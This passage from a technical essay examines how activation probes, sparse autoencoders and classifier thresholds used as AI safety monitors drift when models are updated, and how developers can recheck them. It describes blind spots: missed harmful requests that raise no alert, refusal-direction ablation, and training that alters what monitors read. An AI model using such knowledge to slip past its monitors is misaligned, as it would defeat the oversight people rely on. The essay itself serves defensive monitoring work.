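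Each score starts as a weighted sum of the activation plus an offset, as in a linear probe. Applying an old SAE to a new checkpoint is therefore like running tens of thousands of frozen probes at once, except that nobody chose in advance which property each one detects.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the middle layer of a base model worked well on the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. According to Tsatsos's summary, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of Mistral's performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model.

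That measure is lenient, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. A reconstruction scores zero if the model performs only as well as it does with all activations at that layer set to zero. Zeroing them in Mistral raises the prediction loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores highly. The SAEs also failed on unusually long activation vectors, such as those at the first token, which the main tests left out. Training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed this, while training one from scratch takes 800 million. The SAEs didn't transfer at all in Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different.

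Later work has tested more layers and kinds of training. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The base model's SAEs worked on the instruction-tuned version at layers 1 to 23 but did clearly worse at layer 27, the deepest tested. In *SAEPO* (2026), an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B still reconstructed activations well after reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions fell from 0.957 to 0.932–0.940 after training on maths, and from 0.952 to 0.945–0.949 after training on code.

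### The same dictionary with different features active

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature still means the same thing. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Each SAE had 65,536 features and used 100 at a time.

The reconstructions were about 7–8% worse for the chat model on conversations than for the base model on web text. Most of this came from the change of text, and only 2–3% from the change of model. By this measure, the old dictionary still fitted the chat model at all three depths.

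The team then ran the same text through both models and picked out the tokens whose activations differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of all tokens. For each one, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got results between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a result of 0.25 means the models share only 40.

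Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts in new contexts, which they call feature drift. But the same pattern could appear if a concept's direction rotates, because the old encoder may then give a neighbouring feature a high score even though the model uses the concept exactly as before. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) points out that any change in a fixed SAE's output must come from the model, but this doesn't show whether the concept's use or its direction changed.

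One could separate the two explanations by first mapping the new activations back to the old space, as Duan and Dingeto did. If the original features became active again, the concepts would have only moved. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used affine maps to transfer SAEs between models of different sizes, so such maps can work for a whole dictionary of features.

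The evidence that features matter for refusal is stronger, because Galichin and colleagues changed the model's activations and observed its behavior. In Gemma 2 2B, they found the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts in the base model and the 64 that responded most in the chat model. They used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then removed each approximation from the chat model's activations.

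Removing the version of the refusal direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Removing the version built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. Even the better version had a cosine similarity of just 0.51 to the true direction, so the existing features don't fully account for refusal. The two sets of 64 features had only 5 in common. A monitor that tracked the base model's set would therefore have missed most of the features that responded to harmful prompts in the chat model, even though the SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations well.

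## What must be rechecked before a monitor is reused?

Before reusing a monitor on a new checkpoint, developers need to recheck its threshold first, then its probe and layer. They also need to recheck any explanation of how the model works that the monitor depends on. Even if the probe still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones as well as before, the monitor can raise many times more false alarms or miss half of the harmful requests it used to catch.

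### The same ranking with more false alarms

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign requests and 3 for harmful ones. A monitor with a threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of benign requests and 75% of harmful ones.

An update to the model then multiplies every score by 1.2 and adds 0.5. The benign scores now have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The old threshold is (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.525 standard deviations above the new mean, so it flags 6.4% of benign requests. AUC stays at 0.98 because the update doesn't change the order of the scores.

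The monitor now catches more of the harmful requests (93%), but it also raises many more false alarms. If the service gets a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, false alarms rise from about 10,000 a day to about 64,000, and the share of alerts that concern a harmful request falls from 7% to 1.4%.

If an update instead subtracts 0.5 from every score, the monitor flags 0.2% of benign requests but catches only 57% of harmful ones. AUC is again unchanged, and staff may take the drop in alerts as a good sign.

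Strict thresholds are more fragile because they lie further out in the tail of the benign scores. The table shows the effect of the first update on three thresholds.

| Intended false-positive rate | Threshold | Rate after the update | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 17% | 3.4 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 6.4% | 6.4 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.5% | 15 times |

### Sixteen public updates

Shire and Kim measured this problem in real models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts in one checkpoint and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they applied the same probe and threshold to the next checkpoint. They studied 16 updates to public models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested two of them again on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

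| Type of update | Comparisons | False-positive rate at least doubled | Rate at least halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to instruction-tuned model (plus one new base version) | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| New version of a chat model, or one step of post-training | 9 | 2 | 1 |

The false-positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B v0.1 was instruction-tuned, from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC fell by 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, which was the largest AUC change in any comparison. All 18 probes still passed Duan's criteria, under which a probe fails if its AUC drops by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. A probe at layer 16 of the same model went from flagging 5% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts to flagging 48%.

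Whenever false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. In the table, only the change from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct went the other way. The share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC barely moved (0.978 to 0.973). One case can't show how common such failures are, but they are more dangerous in a safety monitor than extra false alarms, because people don't report missing alerts.

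The table doesn't show that updates to base models are riskier, because Shire and Kim gave every model in the first group raw text, even after instruction tuning, but gave the chat models in the second group their usual chat format. The results for individual post-training steps fit the earlier finding that most of the change comes with SFT. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, and each of the two later steps raised it by only 5–6%. But the input also switched from raw text to the chat format at the SFT step, which may account for some of the rise.

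The tokens a probe reads also matter. The main tests averaged over the tokens in the prompt or the user's message. When Shire and Kim read only the last token of the formatted prompt, the OLMo 2 probe stayed near its target after SFT, while two other probes flagged less than half as many benign prompts as before. They also chose the layers again for this variant, so the token position may not be the only reason for these results.

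Between the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the false-positive rate more than tripled, but CKA gave little sign of this because it was at least 0.993 at every layer tested.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, using LoRA. After 25 steps on safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with at most 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. The safety data seem to have moved benign prompts slightly towards the probe's harmful side, although each result comes from one training run. Training for 100 steps did less damage than training for 25, so a short fine-tune isn't necessarily safe.

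### A check that needs no new labels

In the example, the shift alone would raise the false-positive rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to 2.6%. In 63 comparisons at various layers of the real models, the new mean and standard deviation of the benign scores accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for the mean alone. In the 22 cases where the rate had clearly moved, these figures fell to 77% and 41%.

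This suggests a quick test. The developers keep the benign prompts that they used to set the threshold T, run them through the new model and score them with the old probe. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the old scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ those of the new ones, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)].

In the example, G is 6.4. Shire and Kim's check raises a warning when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. They tested it on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer.

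| Check | Damaged monitors it caught | Undamaged monitors it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUC criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated change, G | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts above the old threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Test for any change in the scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 97% | 54% |

A monitor counts as damaged here if its false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. Simple counting works about as well as the formula, so there is little reason to use a more elaborate method.

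However, benign prompts can't reveal a change that affects only harmful ones. Suppose an update lowers the mean harmful score from 3 to 2 and leaves the benign scores alone. G stays at 1, but the monitor now catches 37% of harmful requests instead of 75%. AUC does change, falling from 0.98 to 0.92. Developers therefore need both checks, which means keeping a stock of labelled harmful prompts as well as benign ones. With 200 harmful prompts, they can measure a detection rate of 75% to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to notice a fall like the one in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

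### Resetting the threshold

If the scores have moved but the ranking is intact, the monitor can be repaired by scoring the stored benign prompts on the new model and choosing the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the example, that threshold is 0.5 + 1.2 × 2.33 = 3.3, and the monitor again catches 75% of harmful requests.

Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the first group of comparisons, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection didn't fully recover for the Mistral-7B probe, which caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on the second dataset, down from 71%. In the other comparisons, detection was close to its old level or above it.

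The number of stored prompts limits how precise the new threshold can be. With 1,000 prompts, a 1% target depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7–1.3%. A monitor with a 0.1% target would need 50,000 prompts to match the relative precision that 5,000 prompts give at 1%.

The stored prompts should also resemble the requests for which the developers first set the threshold. If developers instead use live traffic and keep the share of flagged requests constant, the threshold will be wrong if the share of harmful requests changes at the same time. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, the threshold rose as if the scores had shifted, and detection on the main dataset fell from roughly 40% before the update to 21–23%.

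A probe needs a new threshold even after developers realign it by mapping the new activations back to the old space. Shire and Kim tested realignment in 27 comparisons, the 18 above and nine with their own fine-tunes. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with a general linear map, and in 13 with a pure rotation. One likely reason is that a map fitted to minimise the average error can still be inaccurate for the few benign prompts with extreme scores, which determine the false-positive rate.

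### Matching the remedy to the change

Changing the threshold can help only if the probe still separates the classes. Even a new probe won't correct a wrong theory of how the model uses the information the probe detects. The table lists the signs and remedy for each kind of change.

| What changed | What the developers would see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the level or spread of the scores | AUC holds, but the false-positive or detection rate moves | Reset the threshold |
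| Encoding | The frozen probe's AUC falls, but a fresh probe at the same layer works | Realign or retrain the probe, then reset the threshold |
| Location | A fresh probe at the old layer does worse than one elsewhere, or ablation harms the task most at a different layer | Choose the layer again, retrain the probe, then reset the threshold |
| Order of work, or how the model uses the property | Probes may work as before, but ablating or steering the layer has a different effect on behaviour | Redo the causal analysis |

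It makes sense to test for these changes in the table's order, since each test takes more work than the one before. A drop in the frozen probe's AUC doesn't show what caused it, so the next step is to train fresh probes at every layer. If the fresh probe at the old layer restores the lost AUC, as it usually did in Duan's tests, the encoding changed within that layer and the monitor can keep reading from it.

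A slightly higher AUC at another layer isn't enough reason to move a monitor, because the new best layer can be many layers away while the old one remains nearly as good, as may have happened in Sinha and colleagues' Llama model. Newly trained probes show only where a property is readable. If the monitor is meant to track a particular step in the model's processing, the developers need ablation or patching to find where that step now happens.

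In a merged or deepened model, a layer number from the original model may no longer identify a single layer. SOLAR's 48 layers contain two copies of Mistral's layer 20, at positions 20 and 36. A probe trained on that Mistral layer could be tried first at either position, but after further training, neither copy is guaranteed to do what the original layer did.

### When the monitor depends on a circuit

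Suppose researchers find that a model refuses a harmful request when a signal in layer 12 exceeds 2, and that attention heads in layer 20 carry this signal to the answer. They build a monitor that alerts staff to harmful requests with a signal below 2, because they expect the model to refuse the rest.

Further training then makes the heads in layer 20 respond only when the signal exceeds 3. Layer 12 hasn't changed, so the probe's scores, AUC and false-positive rate are the same as before. But the model now answers harmful requests whose signal is between 2 and 3, and the monitor doesn't flag them.

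An accuracy check compares a probe's score with a label. The circuit explanation also requires that the model acts on the signal, that the signal travels through these heads, and that no other route matters. Any of these can become false while the probe stays accurate. For example, Laubrock's base models represented whether a negated statement was true but gave the opposite answer. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models which found that a stable AUC for a harm probe does not guarantee that the model still refuses.

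Fine-tuning may create new computational routes through a model, since it added heads to the circuit that Prakash and colleagues studied. A monitor that measures only the original heads could still look accurate, even though some of the model's performance now comes from heads it does not measure.

Rechecking a known circuit takes less work than discovering it did. A researcher can run the circuit alone on the new checkpoint and compare it with the whole model, as Prakash and colleagues did, then disable the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. If a lot survives, the model has another way to produce it. The researcher can also change the signal directly. In the refusal example, raising it from 1 to 2.5 would have turned an answer into a refusal before the update but would have no effect afterwards, a difference that the accuracy check missed.

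### Monitors in production

Google has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed these probes.

In the experiments, each probe read one layer from the middle of the model. The team chose each probe's threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of errors that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Even a modest upward shift in scores on ordinary traffic would therefore increase the weighted error substantially.

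New kinds of input can make a probe fail even if the model stays the same. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the many harmless tokens diluted the score. A probe that used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the hidden ones. An update that lets users submit longer prompts could therefore break a monitor without changing any layer's role, and a recheck that used only the old, short test prompts would not reveal the failure.

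Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe, which classifies the clear cases, with a full language model, which handles the uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reusing this setup means rechecking two thresholds, one at each end of the uncertain range. The setup also makes some failures less serious, because a benign request whose score moves into the uncertain range uses extra computing but isn't necessarily blocked.

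Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar design, which combines linear probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 with a small separate classifier. Anthropic set the system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. The first update in the example would have thrown off a threshold this strict by a factor of 15. The separate classifier gives some protection because it reads the text and doesn't depend on how the main model encodes it. The errors of the probes and the separate classifier were also more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers.

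Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that the team now focuses mainly on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, which makes it riskier to rely on what a model writes. According to Lindsey, monitors that read activations aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence, but they catch some problems that other methods miss.

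Anthropic has audited models with a tool that translates activations into text. The tool is closely tied to the model it reads, because both of its parts start as copies of that model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

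If the target model's encoding shifts, a translator trained on the old checkpoint might still write fluent descriptions that are wrong. Developers can first check the reconstruction error, which requires no labels. But a low error isn't enough, since Galichin and colleagues' sparse autoencoders reconstructed a chat model's activations well even where different features were active. Developers would also have to test whether the descriptions still predict what the model does.

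### How much checking is worth the cost

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computing. On a service with a million requests a day, rescoring a thousand stored prompts adds only about a thousandth of one day's traffic. In the example, this check could prevent more than 50,000 extra false alarms a day, so it is hard to see a good reason to skip it after any update.

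"Any update" should include changes that leave the weights alone, such as a new chat format or default system prompt, because these also change the activations that the probe reads. It should also include quantization. Duan's small changes in AUC after quantization suggest that the probe still ranks inputs about as well as before, but they don't show that the old threshold still works. New hardware seems to matter much less. When Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate differed by less than 0.3% of its value.

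Retraining a probe takes more work, mainly because someone has to label the data. Shire and Kim's probes used 4,000 labelled prompts each, and a developer can reuse such a set as long as its labels still apply. In Google's experiments, however, training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. It therefore seems reasonable to retrain only when the frozen probe's AUC or detection rate has fallen. It also seems sensible to test fresh probes at every layer after SFT on a base model, safety fine-tuning, a merge or a change in depth.

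Causal analysis takes more expert time than the other checks, and few developers could repeat it for every minor release. They rarely need to if a monitor only has to recognise harmful requests, because a labelled test measures that directly. The analysis is worth repeating when the safety case relies on a claim about how the model uses a property, especially after training aimed at the relevant behaviour. Training that rewards a model for satisfying a monitor is a particular concern, because it can change what the monitor reads even when the model's behaviour looks fine, as one run in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) showed.

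How much work a recheck takes also depends on what the developers have kept. Resetting a threshold requires the original benign prompts, not just their old scores. Realignment requires the previous checkpoint or its saved activations, and measuring detection requires labelled harmful prompts that nobody has used for training. Storing all this takes little effort at release time, but developers who haven't kept it may have to rebuild the monitor from scratch.
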